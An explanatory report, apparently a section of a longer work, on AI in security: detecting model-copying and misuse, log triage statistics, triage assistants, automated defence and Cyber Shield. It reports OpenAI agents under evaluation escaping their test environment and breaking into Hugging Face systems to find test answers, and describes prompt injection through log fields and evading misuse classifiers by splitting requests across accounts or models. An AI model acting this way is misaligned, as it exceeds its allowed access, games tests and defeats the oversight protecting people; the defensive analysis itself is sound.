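An attacker can try to defeat both account detection and misuse screening by spreading ordinary-looking requests over many accounts for months. This is expensive for someone copying a model, who needs a very large number of answers and so has to maintain thousands of accounts. Any payment card or network address that accounts share may also reveal the others. Anthropic found Moonshot's network even though the average account sent fewer than six requests a day. Nobody outside the copying companies knows how many such networks Anthropic has missed.

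Slowing down a copier can also help a developer keep its lead, because the copied model soon becomes outdated and the copy is then less valuable. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Delay helps less if the copier needs little data, and Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

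Someone seeking help with a weapon or a fraud may need only a few dozen answers, and could split the project into 40 harmless-looking questions, each asked from a different account. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time would have nothing to flag, and 40 requests are too few to stand out in the traffic. To connect them, the developer would have to record what people ask and compare the records across accounts. That means examining many innocent users' conversations, and some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record. Anthropic says state-linked researchers have exploited such arrangements.

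Attackers can also hide by sharing an account. In another of Anthropic's cases, someone used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller, and more than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages through it within days, so its history was weak evidence about any one of them. The draft took about an hour, and the classifiers didn't block it because the research could also serve legitimate purposes.

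Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked, as some developers already do for cybersecurity. Such checks are feasible for skills that few customers need, but they would not work for general coding and reasoning, which most customers pay for and the copiers mainly want.

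## Using AI to audit logs and detect intrusions

An intruder who gets past encryption and access control still leaves traces. Computers record who logs in, which files they open and where they send data. Security teams use software to search these records, called telemetry, for signs of an attack. The search is hard mainly because ordinary activity is far more common than attacks.

### From records to alerts

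Suppose a thief logs in with an engineer's stolen password at three in the morning and starts copying training data. A typical detection system handles the evidence in five steps:

1. Programs on each machine send their records to a central store.
2. Rules compare the records with descriptions of known attacks. One common rule looks for an "impossible traveller", an account that logs in from two distant places within a few minutes.
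3. Anomaly detection compares the records with the account's usual activity. Here it might flag the hour of the login and the amount of copying.
4. Correlation groups flagged records that concern the same account or machine, so that an analyst sees one alert instead of fifty.
5. Triage sorts the alerts by how likely and how serious they are. Analysts have traditionally done this themselves, and some now use language models to help.

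The store has to resist tampering, because the thief will want to delete the record of the login. One method is a hash chain. For each new record rᵢ, the system computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ),

where H is a hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the hash from the previous record. Changing or deleting one record changes every later hash. The thief could recompute them all, so the system regularly sends the latest hash to a separate machine. An auditor can then detect changes to anything recorded before that point. A hash chain can't show that a record was true to begin with, however, and an intruder who controls a machine can make it send false records or none.

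### Unusual activity and malicious activity

A simple anomaly detector measures how far today's activity is from the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where x is today's value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of normal variation. If an engineer usually opens 200 files a day with a standard deviation of 40, a day with 1,000 files gives z = 20. The detector will flag it but can't tell whether someone stole her login or her manager gave her a new project. A thief who adds 30 files to her usual 200 gives z = 0.75, which looks normal.

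In 2010, Sommer and Paxson used this difference between unusual and malicious activity to explain why machine learning had worked better for filtering spam than for detecting intrusions. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, then classifies new messages by how closely they resemble each. An anomaly detector learns only from ordinary activity, so it has to treat anything different as a possible attack. Network activity varies so much that new but harmless activity appears all the time.

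Training on examples of real attacks avoids part of this problem, but experts have to label the examples, which is expensive. Rhode (2023), in *AI for Security*, also warns that public test data can make a product look better than it is. Such data may contain only attacks that other methods have already caught, so testing on it is a poor measure of how well the product detects attacks that everyone has missed.

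### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, 10 of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it flags one harmless event in a thousand. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are real, is

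9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If analysts spent ten minutes on each alert, the company would need more than 200 of them working eight-hour shifts. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change the precision. To reach 50% precision, the detector could raise only about 10 false alarms a day, which requires a false-positive rate of one in a million.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) works through a smaller case, in which a system produces a million records a day and two intrusions leave ten records each. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, two-thirds of alarms would be real if the detector caught every malicious record, and 58% would be real if it caught only 70% of them. The share of real alarms therefore depends far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson also cites research suggesting that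 most people who run power stations and paper mills would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false.

These calculations treat each event separately, which makes the defender's position look worse than it is. If all 10 malicious events belong to one attack, the defender needs to notice only one. A strict detector that catches each event half the time would notice at least one with probability

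1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%,

provided its misses are independent. A company can therefore accept a detector that misses many events if it raises far fewer false alarms. The misses won't be independent, though, if the attacker uses a method that the detector can't see at all.

### Combining signals

Correlating alerts from different detectors can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose one detector watches logins and another watches data transfers, each with the accuracy given above, and the system raises an alert only when both flag the same activity. If their mistakes are independent, both will flag one in a million harmless events (0.001 × 0.001). The table also shows the result if a tenth of the harmless events that trigger the login detector also trigger the transfer detector.

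| Alert when | True alerts a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags an event | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Both do, with independent mistakes | 9.8 | 10 | 50% |
| Both do, with a shared cause for one mistake in ten | 9.8 | 1,000 | 1% |

Suspicious signs in a log often share a single cause. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed a manager whose language model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft. The transfers were large and encrypted, and they ran at night. A backup schedule explains all three signs, so seeing them together adds little evidence of theft. Checking the transfers against the list of scheduled jobs would help more than adding a fourth sign of the same kind.

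Two detectors can also miss an attack for the same reason. If both depend on records from the same server, an intruder who stops that server's logging leaves both without the data they need.

### Triage by a language model

Language models are poorly suited to reading every event. One company's security chief told Thurner's group that the company produces millions of log entries a day, far too many to feed to a model. Accuracy is also a problem. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites a 2024 system whose F1 score was at most 0.45 out of 1 when it looked for anomalies in logs as they arrived. F1 is low if many of the flagged entries are normal or many anomalies are missed. Newer models would probably do better, but running them on every event would still be expensive.

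Giving a model only the alerts raised by software that is cheaper to run makes more sense. In the earlier example, that means about 10,000 alerts a day instead of 10 million events. If the model correctly dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real alerts, analysts would receive about 100 false alarms and 9 real alerts a day. To reduce the false alarms to 10, the model would have to misjudge only one harmless alert in a thousand. Researchers would need to test it on thousands of harmless alerts to measure a rate that low.

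Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, describe a triage assistant they built for a university's security operations centre, the team that monitors its systems. When an alert reports a connection to a suspicious outside address, the assistant typically does the following:

1. It checks the address with services that list known malicious sites.
2. It searches the logs for the internal address that made the connection.
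3. It uses the network's records to find which device had that address at the time.
4. It looks up the device's registered owner.
5. It drafts a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommended action.

Each query depends on the previous answer, so an analyst working by hand spends much of the time copying values between systems. The assistant can read data in these systems but can't change it. It mostly used a 30-billion-parameter model on a machine inside the centre, which kept sensitive records off outside servers.

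### Evidence from security teams

Six experienced analysts used the assistant on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, compares the assistant's verdicts with the ones the analysts filed.

| Assistant's verdict | Analyst filed "benign" | Analyst filed "uncertain" | Analyst filed "malicious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
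| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant was often too cautious. It labelled 26 alerts uncertain that analysts judged benign, and 15 of these came from a rule about a tunnelling service, which makes a private computer reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up such tunnels, but the assistant had no source for this information.

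It also made some plain errors. In one report it treated malware that the alert cited only as a background example as if it had been found on the machine. In another it invented a suspicious web address, and the analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

The study can't show how many attacks the assistant missed. Analysts agreed with all 38 of its benign verdicts, but nobody independently reinvestigated those alerts. The analysts also chose which alerts to give it, so the sample may contain more easy cases than usual.

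Banstola and colleagues estimate that the assistant saved its three main users 30 to 50% of their time, but they relied on the analysts' estimates of how long they took without it. One analyst estimated that a usual alert took about 15 minutes without the assistant, and took a median of 7.6 minutes with it. Another estimated 8 minutes for routine alerts and 20 to 30 for complex ones, and took a median of 20.6 with the assistant. The recorded times include interruptions, so they overstate the work involved. The researchers had also built the tool they were evaluating.

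*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a stronger type of experiment, though the study comes from Microsoft, which makes the agent being tested. Analysts sorted emails that users had reported as possible phishing, either with or without the agent's help. Those with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. If that is a relative gain in the share of correct verdicts, the analysts without the agent were right at most about 56% of the time, which left unusual room for improvement. Part of the gain in speed came from the agent putting the most suspicious emails first, which raises the number of attacks found per minute even if analysts judge each email no faster.

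Bono also found that analysts didn't simply accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious, so false alarms are less of a worry. A malicious email wrongly judged benign is more dangerous, because it may go to the bottom of the queue, where nobody reads it closely.

Analysts elsewhere have used language models for more modest tasks. The survey of alert screening describes a field study in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months. About 31% asked what a command did, and 22% asked for help with writing or editing. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and found a similar preference. Most valued language models for writing reports and summarising news about threats, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. The interview findings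 are opinions, some of them about models that are now old.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) tests whether a model can answer questions about 57 tables of security logs by following a chain of evidence, such as from a suspicious login to the file the intruder opened. The best model in July 2025 scored 0.606 out of 1, but much stronger models have appeared since. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, 2026) tested five leading models on logs from Linux and Windows machines, with more than 50 scenarios and four tasks. Performance varied with the task, the model's size, the wording of the prompt and the format of the logs, so a security team can't assume that a model will do as well on the team's logs as it did in a benchmark.

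### Blind spots and shifting baselines

Detectors can't find an attack that the logs didn't record. A company may have turned off detailed logging to save money, or an intruder may have stopped it. An alarm can be triggered when a server suddenly stops sending records, but not when it has never sent any. Missing records also affect triage. On 12 of the 108 alerts in the university study, analysts had to fill in details by hand because the assistant's searches returned nothing. Many of the practitioners in Thurner's study blamed poor results on their own organisations, whose security products often don't share data.

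Ordinary behaviour also changes. When a company adopts a new file-sharing service, everyone's activity becomes unusual at once, and a detector trained on last year's records may raise thousands of false alarms. Continually retraining the detector on recent records can avoid this, but Axelsson notes that an attacker can then train it to accept an attack. A thief who increases an account's downloads by 5% a day would reach ten times the original amount in 48 days without a sudden jump. Comparing the account with an older baseline, or with the accounts of colleagues in the same job, would expose the increase, but it would also bring back some of the false alarms that retraining was meant to remove.

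Many intruders avoid malicious software. They log in with stolen credentials and use the administration tools already on the machine, so a rule that looks for known malware misses them. The defender has to work out whether this person had a reason to use that tool on that day, and the answer may be in a work calendar or a colleague's memory instead of a log. Correlation and local knowledge are most useful in these cases, where a general-purpose language model has the least relevant information.

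### Attacks on the reader of the logs

Using a language model for triage gives attackers a new target, because they write some of the text it reads. A web server may record the name a visitor's browser reports, and a login system may record whatever someone types as a username. An attacker can use either to tell the model that the activity is an approved test. Phishing triage is even more exposed, since the attacker writes the whole email. Practitioners in Thurner's study brought up prompt injection without being asked, mostly as a danger they expected rather than one they had faced.

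Read-only tools limit the damage an injected instruction can do. It couldn't make the university's assistant delete records or unlock an account, but it could still make it return a false "benign" verdict. Restricting the model to a one-word answer, as FIDES can, wouldn't prevent this, because the verdict is only one word. A safer arrangement lets the model flag activity as suspicious but never clear it, so that an alert from a reliable rule always reaches a person. This saves the company less time than it hoped.

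Security teams should be wary of high detection rates in a vendor's tests, since *The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences tested only on fixed attacks are much weaker against attackers who adapt.

Analysts can also rely too much on the model's reports. Thurner's interviewees rated this as the greatest of five risks, ahead of invented facts. One manager described how analysts skip a review because the model has been right so far, then skip another, until the model makes most of the decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few practitioners admitted that they didn't always check its output. Teams want the model's help because they are tired and short of time, but this also makes them more likely to skip checks.

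The university's analysts at first checked almost everything, and they hardly used the assistant until the researchers made it attach a screenshot of each web page it had consulted. Ordinary software took the screenshots, and the text-only model couldn't have faked them, so an analyst could confirm a claim at a glance. In the last four weeks, the assistant handled nearly half of the centre's alerts, and one analyst said they no longer worked without it. A screenshot can show that evidence is genuine, but not that the model looked for the right evidence. A team can test whether its analysts still notice errors by occasionally adding a simulated attack, wrongly labelled "benign", to the queue.

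### Detecting AI agents

AI agents affect both attackers and defenders. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing mainly for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, expect agents to be harder to detect than human attackers or ordinary malware. Much of their argument is a forecast, because few confirmed attacks by agents are available to study.

Speed is the most obvious difference between an AI intruder and a human one. An agent can read a file, choose its next step and act on it within seconds, all day and night. Commands that arrive faster than anyone could type are easy to spot in a log. But companies increasingly run their own agents, which work at the same speed with the same tools and may open thousands of files overnight. Fast activity at night was once good evidence of an intruder, but it becomes weaker evidence as a company deploys more agents.

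Agents can also attack many targets at once. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used its Claude Code agent against about 30 organisations. The company attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. More attacks make each alert more likely to be real, but only slightly. In the earlier example, ten times as many malicious events would raise precision from 0.1% to about 1%. The analysts would still have 10,000 false alarms, along with ten times as many real attacks to investigate.

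Agents may leave recognisable traces, such as patterns in their network traffic or habits in the code they write. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect these traces to be short-lived, because they can change with each new model or update to the software around it. In 2025, Google documented malware called PROMPTFLUX, which was designed to have a language model rewrite its code every hour. A detection rule that matches one version would miss the next. But malware that steals files still has to open them and send them somewhere, so detectors that monitor those actions remain somewhat useful.

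Anthropic could see the 2025 campaign because the attackers ran it through one company's model. An attacker can avoid this kind of detection by dividing the work between models. Mittelsteadt's group cites an experiment in which researchers tried to produce malicious code with two models, one of them weaker but less restricted. They succeeded 43% of the time when they split the task between the models and 3% of the time when they used either one alone. Each provider then sees only requests that look harmless, and nobody monitors a model that attackers run on their own machines. The whole attack may then be visible only in the victim's logs.

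One proposal is to give each legitimate agent a signed credential that verifies its identity and accompanies everything it does. Attackers' agents wouldn't have a valid credential unless they stole one, so a company could focus on activity that looks automated but has no known owner. The company could also use the credentials to check whether its own agents are staying within their assigned tasks. But it couldn't tell from a credential that an attacker had taken over a legitimate agent through prompt injection, because the credential would still be valid.

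Decoy systems, known as honeypots, largely avoid the base-rate problem. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to a decoy server holding fake model weights, so almost any login is worth investigating. A decoy could also contain a written instruction that a person would ignore but a language model might follow, which would suggest that the intruder is an AI agent. However, attackers can train or instruct their agents to look out for decoys, and a company's own agents may access one by mistake.

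Small chances of detection can add up over the many steps of an intrusion. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling by Lohn in which small improvements in detection sharply reduced attackers' success. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that two models could complete a simulated 32-step intrusion on a small, weakly defended network. If each step carried an independent 5% chance of detection, an agent would finish unnoticed 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 10% per step, this falls to 3%. An agent that fails and tries again gives the defender more chances to notice it. But an alert helps only if someone acts on it before the agent finishes, and an agent may complete the remaining steps while an analyst is still reading the alert.

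## Letting AI act on a detected threat

Software can cut off a suspicious account within a second of an alert, while an analyst may need fifteen minutes to investigate. But software can lock out an innocent employee, or shut down a service that thousands of people are using. What it should be allowed to do without an analyst's approval depends on how likely the attack is to be real and how much damage a wrong response could do.

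### Four degrees of automation

An AI system can advise people, prepare an action for their approval, act within limits they set in advance, or choose its own actions.

| Degree | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advising | Summarising reports of new attacks for an analyst | Decide what to do and do it |
| Preparing an action | Drafting a firewall rule that would block a suspicious address | Approve or reject the rule |
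| Acting within pre-approved limits | Ending an account's sessions when it logs in from two countries within ten minutes | Set the limits and review the actions afterwards |
| Choosing actions freely | Deciding whether to isolate a server, reroute its traffic or set up a decoy | Set the goal and audit the results |

Many companies already let software act within limits by writing playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps that run when certain conditions are met. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) doesn't count playbooks as agentic defence, because a person chose the response when writing the playbook. An agentic system assesses the circumstances and picks one of several responses itself, though its designers normally rule some actions out.

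An agent can be given more freedom with some actions than with others. *Tips for Leaders on Delegating Security Work to AI Agents*, a checklist for security managers, gives the example of an agent that reads mailboxes on its own but needs approval for each message it deletes. It also recommends making an action easier to undo before automating it, for instance by having the agent disable unused firewall rules instead of deleting them. Permission to act without approval should expire unless a named person renews it.

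Some threats leave no time for approval. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that a power grid may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. If an attack takes days, a ten-minute wait may do little harm. Approval also helps only if the approver pays attention, so the checklist suggests that someone else recheck a sample of the approved actions.

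### When acting is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows how strong the evidence should be before a system acts. Suppose a needless action costs C, an unanswered attack costs L, and p is the probability that the attack is real. Assume for now that the action stops the whole loss and costs nothing when it is justified. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p)C, and the expected cost of doing nothing is pL. Acting is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)C, which means

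p > C / (C + L).

If needlessly isolating a laptop costs £100 in lost work and an attack that spreads from it costs £50,000, the threshold is 100 / 50,100, or about 0.2%. The company should isolate the laptop even if 499 out of 500 such alarms are false. For a payment system that costs £2 million to shut down needlessly and £5 million to leave under attack, the threshold is 2 / 7, or about 29%.

Banstola and colleagues' trial of a triage assistant gives a rough idea of which actions an AI's verdicts could justify. Analysts agreed with 73% of its "malicious" verdicts, well above the thresholds for isolating the laptop and for stopping the payment system. They judged 5% of its "uncertain" alerts malicious, which is above only the laptop's threshold. They found no attacks among its 38 "benign" alerts, but with so few alerts, the true share of attacks could still be as high as about 8%. The team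 would need about 1,500 such alerts without an attack to be reasonably sure that the share was below the laptop's threshold.

Poor estimates of p are therefore a serious problem for the rule. A language model can estimate that an attack is 40% likely, but the estimate is useful only if about 40% of the cases given that figure turn out to be attacks. Checking this takes many past cases, which few companies have, and the results may not apply to a new kind of attack. If the true figure were 20%, the company would shut down the payment system when it should have kept the system running.

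The costs are uncertain too. A response often stops only part of the loss, because the intruder has already copied some files, and it usually costs something even when the attack is real. If the company always pays C and the action prevents a share s of the loss, acting is worthwhile only when

p > C / (sL).

If shutting down the payment system prevents half the loss, the threshold rises from 29% to 80%. If it prevents less than 40% of the loss, a shutdown isn't worthwhile even when the attack is certain. The £100 figure for the laptop could also be far too low if a surgeon needs that laptop during an operation. And a company that isolates hundreds of laptops for every real attack may overwhelm its support staff, which makes each further mistake more expensive.

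Choosing a smaller action can help more than improving the estimate. ITWeb's *Cyber Insight urges businesses to test what happens*, which comes from a security vendor, describes suspicious activity on an account that approves supplier payments, shortly before a payment run. Ending the session could interrupt an attacker, while disabling the account could also stop legitimate work. The company might instead hold payments to new recipients until someone has phoned them. If the hold costs £20,000 and prevents the same £5 million loss, the first formula gives a threshold of 0.4%.

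### The NCSC's five factors

In September 2026, the NCSC published *One does not simply defend agentically*, in which Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, presents a framework for judging how risky it is to automate a defensive action. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) gives the framework's five factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Roughly, these cover how many people and systems an action affects, how badly it could disrupt them, how much the organisation depends on them, how well people can foresee the effects, and how easily they can undo them.

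The table applies the factors to three actions at an imaginary company. The ratings are illustrative and don't come from the NCSC. A token is a temporary credential that keeps a user logged in, and a VPN lets staff outside the office connect to the company's network.

| Factor | Revoking one token | Changing a firewall rule | Patching the VPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One user | Everyone whose traffic the rule covers | Everyone working remotely |
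| Impact | The user has to log in again | A service may lose its connection | Remote staff may lose access to everything |
| Criticality | Usually low | Depends on the service | High |
| Predictability | High | Low if nobody knows every connection | Moderate, since the maker hasn't tested the patch with this company's settings |
| Reversibility | Immediate | Quick, though lost orders may not return | Possibly hours, especially if administrators also connect through the VPN |

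The company could let software automatically revoke a user's token, but not the token of a service account that runs the nightly backup. It could have an AI prepare firewall changes for approval, and perhaps let it block a single outside address for an hour. A person should decide when to install the VPN patch, after testing it on a spare gateway. They can't wait long, because attackers may already be using the flaw that the patch fixes.

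The factors help a company estimate C and how uncertain it is. They don't cover the probability of an attack or the damage from ignoring one, so a company also needs something like the threshold rule. A risky action can still be right when the evidence is strong and the alternative is worse.

ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* notes that the lowest-risk actions often involve advising a person rather than changing a system. Chismon wants research into proving that other actions are safe. For example, an AI might analyse traffic logs to show that a company knows every route its customers use to connect, or examine a program's code to identify every network connection it could make. Either would make the effects of a firewall change easier to predict. Examining the code is more promising for rare events, because three months of logs could miss a connection that the accounts department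 uses once a year.

Someone also has to answer for what an automated defence does. Martin reports that Chismon thinks some directors would see a defensive mistake that shuts down the company's systems as much like a successful attack, except that they would have someone to complain to. Yazdinejad's group argue that if software isolates a substation by itself, responsibility is spread across its designers, vendors and operators. The action may also disrupt a neighbouring country's grid before anyone there hears about it. The group want designers to set the limits of the system's authority in advance, specify when it must involve a person, and keep records that let investigators reconstruct each decision.

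### Autonomous defence agents in tests

Researchers have mostly tested autonomous defenders in simulated networks, often training them by reinforcement learning. The defender tries actions, gains or loses points for the results, and gradually learns which actions score well. CybORG, a widely used simulator that Australian researchers developed and released as open source, has been used in a series of public contests since 2021.

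In the second contest, an agent defended about a dozen simulated machines. It lost one point each time it restored a machine from a clean copy, and ten for each turn in which the attacker disrupted the most important server. Restoring a machine was therefore worthwhile if doing so had more than a 10% chance of preventing one such turn. Good agents learned this kind of trade-off, but they could practise against the same scripted attackers they would face in the contest.

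*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research for Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute. A summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes several obstacles to using such agents on real networks, including the number of possible actions. If a network has ten computers with ten programs each, and each program has ten security settings, an agent has 1,000 settings it can change. There are a billion possible sequences of three such changes, and a real company may have thousands of computers.

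Lohn and colleagues suggest dividing the work among narrower agents. One agent might treat each computer as either clean or infected and decide whether to isolate it, while another watches the programs running on that computer and reports whether the computer is infected. The agents also need a separate store of information about past attacks, because a model small enough to run on the defended machines can't hold much of it.

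Goals are hard to specify as well. An agent told only to keep systems free of malware could succeed by switching them all off. Adding a penalty for downtime prevents this, but someone has to decide how many minutes of downtime are as bad as one stolen file. The answer differs between a hospital and an online shop, so an agent trained for one may make poor decisions for the other.

Language models can skip some of this training because their earlier training covers concepts such as firewalls, and they can take instructions about an organisation's priorities. In 2025, Castro and colleagues placed language models alongside reinforcement learning agents in CybORG's fourth contest environment and reported strengths and weaknesses in both. The language models could explain their choices, which helps human reviewers, but a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong choice.

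*When AI leaves the lab* describes how a UK government team used six language-model agents to check the government's public code repositories for security flaws. The agents worked in sequence, each challenging the one before. In one case, an agent lowered the rating of a suspected flaw after finding a backup mechanism. The agents only advised, and a member of the team checked every line, confirmed whether the flaw was exposed, and dealt with false positives. The work therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if agents could change live systems.

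Nobody has shown that good results in simulation carry over to real networks without close human control. In 2023, Lohn and colleagues knew of no autonomous defence system in real use. Three years later, Yazdinejad and colleagues still described fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage, although automatic responses within fixed limits are common. Currently, a system defending an electricity substation might block suspicious traffic by itself, but it would need a person's permission to change the controls that protect the equipment. Researchers can make tests more realistic by running real operating systems on virtual machines, but this is slower than simulation, so agents get less practice. It still leaves out most of the employees, customers and forgotten old programs that a mistake could affect.

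### Cyber Shield

The UK government nevertheless plans to use AI agents for national defence. Ministers announced the idea of a Cyber Shield in April 2026. The following month, GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said it had drawn up a blueprint. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reports that the system is meant to protect infrastructure such as energy, water, healthcare and transport. The government has since announced £60 million for the first phase, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

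"Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists what the NCSC thinks this requires:

- AI that is reliable and explainable enough to use on live systems
- agents that work under each organisation's control and can communicate securely with one another
- automatic discovery and repair of vulnerabilities
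- rapid sharing of information between organisations, to detect and contain intruders
- national scanning for exposed systems
- automatic blocking of known malicious websites and networks across the country

ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* explains that the agents would start by finding weaknesses and threats, and only later repair them automatically. This order fits the five factors, since a mistaken report does less harm than a mistaken repair.

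The main criticism is that many organisations still lack basic security. A critic quoted by SecurityBrief UK asks how autonomous repair would work on networks that can't keep up with ordinary patching. The critic notes that the NCSC itself blames many successful attacks on outdated systems and late updates. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse says he often finds weak passwords and badly configured systems, which an agent looking for software flaws might miss. Michael Adjej of Illumio worries about old equipment and whether public bodies can afford to run AI on this scale. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks who will act on all the weaknesses the agents find.

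Most of these critics work for companies that sell security products, but their point about old systems is strong. An agent can't install a patch that the maker never wrote. It could disconnect the old machine instead, but organisations often keep old machines because something essential depends on them, so disconnecting them is disruptive. Agents could help more with systems whose available patches nobody has had time to install, provided someone has worked out how to test and reverse each change.

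The NCSC said in July that the project faces "significant delivery challenges", and Chismon wrote in September that organisations can't yet rely on agentic defence. The NCSC's November advice on automated attack tools still puts basic measures first, because defensive programmes will take time to mature, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

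### Attackers who provoke a response

An attacker can deliberately trigger an automatic response to cause harm. Many login systems lock an account after several wrong passwords, so someone who enters wrong passwords for every employee can lock out the whole company without breaking into anything. An attacker can also forge the sender's address in some kinds of network traffic. If an attack appears to come from a company's payment provider, a firewall that automatically blocks hostile addresses may cut off the company's payments.

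Better detection doesn't necessarily prevent harmful automated responses, because the detector may correctly identify an attack that was meant to trigger the response. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Rik Ferguson of Forescout warns that the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack, particularly for medical and industrial equipment.

Companies can limit the damage from automatic responses by listing services that the software may never block and by capping the number of actions it can take without approval. For example, a system might lock at most ten accounts an hour before it has to ask a person. An attacker could then trigger ten lockouts and start the real attack while the system waits for approval. The company can make this harder by reserving some of the hourly lockouts for its most sensitive accounts. It can also choose responses that are less useful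 to an attacker, such as slowing repeated login attempts instead of locking the account.

### Manipulated response agents

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous when the model that reads the logs can also act on them. A triage assistant with read-only tools can at worst give a wrong verdict. If the assistant can also isolate machines, an attacker could plant a line in a log that causes it to disconnect a healthy server or reconnect an infected one.

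Information-flow control is difficult to use for an agent that responds to threats. FIDES, for example, allows an action with consequences only if the decision is based on trusted data. But a response agent must base its decisions on logs and emails that attackers helped to write, so it could hardly act under this rule. A company can instead give the agent a short list of actions that do little harm if an attacker triggers them. For instance, the agent could isolate a laptop on its own but need a person's approval to reconnect one.

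Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because an attacker who manipulates the model may also get it to ignore its instructions. Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, reports that the NCSC's interim guidance from August advises organisations not to rely on a model's built-in safety features. The NCSC also calls for each agent to have its own identity and for organisations to have a way to shut it down. Separate identities let an organisation cut off one agent without stopping the others. Each agent's credentials also need strong protection, since a thief could use them to lock out the security team directly.

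### A defect that reaches every machine

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which watches customers' computers for attacks. The update contained data for new detection rules that expected 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checks had missed the mismatch. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to suspend services.

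CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again whenever they restarted, before they could download the correction. Staff had to repair them one at a time, often by hand, so recovery was very slow. A company judging whether a change can be reversed therefore has to consider how the affected machines will recover, as well as how fast the supplier can withdraw a mistake.

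The outage came from an update distributed by ordinary software, not from a decision by an AI system. But AI-driven defences could fail in a similar way if many organisations use the same model. A person who misjudges an alert usually disrupts one company, whereas a shared model could make the same wrong decision at thousands of companies within minutes.

Suppliers can reduce this risk by releasing changes in stages. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company introduced staged releases after the outage and gave customers more control over when they receive updates. But staged releases make the other machines wait longer for protection against new attacks. The same trade-off will apply when Cyber Shield blocks malicious websites nationally. Blocking a site everywhere at once gives criminals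 the least time to use it, but if the site turns out to belong to a hospital equipment supplier, every hospital loses access at the same time.

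## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models, working as agents, left their isolated test environment and entered part of Hugging Face's production systems through the software that processes uploaded datasets. They were looking for the answers to the test. No person directed the attack, and it encountered access controls, a language model that triages alerts, and a human security team, so it shows how these defences work together on a real network.

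Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a longer technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the longer account in detail. OpenAI published a technical report in August.

### From the first action to disclosure

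The table combines dates from noze's summary and the report by OpenAI. The counts are the agents' actions that Hugging Face could recover afterwards.

| Date in July | Recorded actions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | Agents reach the public internet from OpenAI's test environment |
| 9 | 3,779 | First action in Hugging Face's record, at 02:28 UTC, still outside its systems |
| 10 | 1,135 | Agents find exposed credentials of Hugging Face users |
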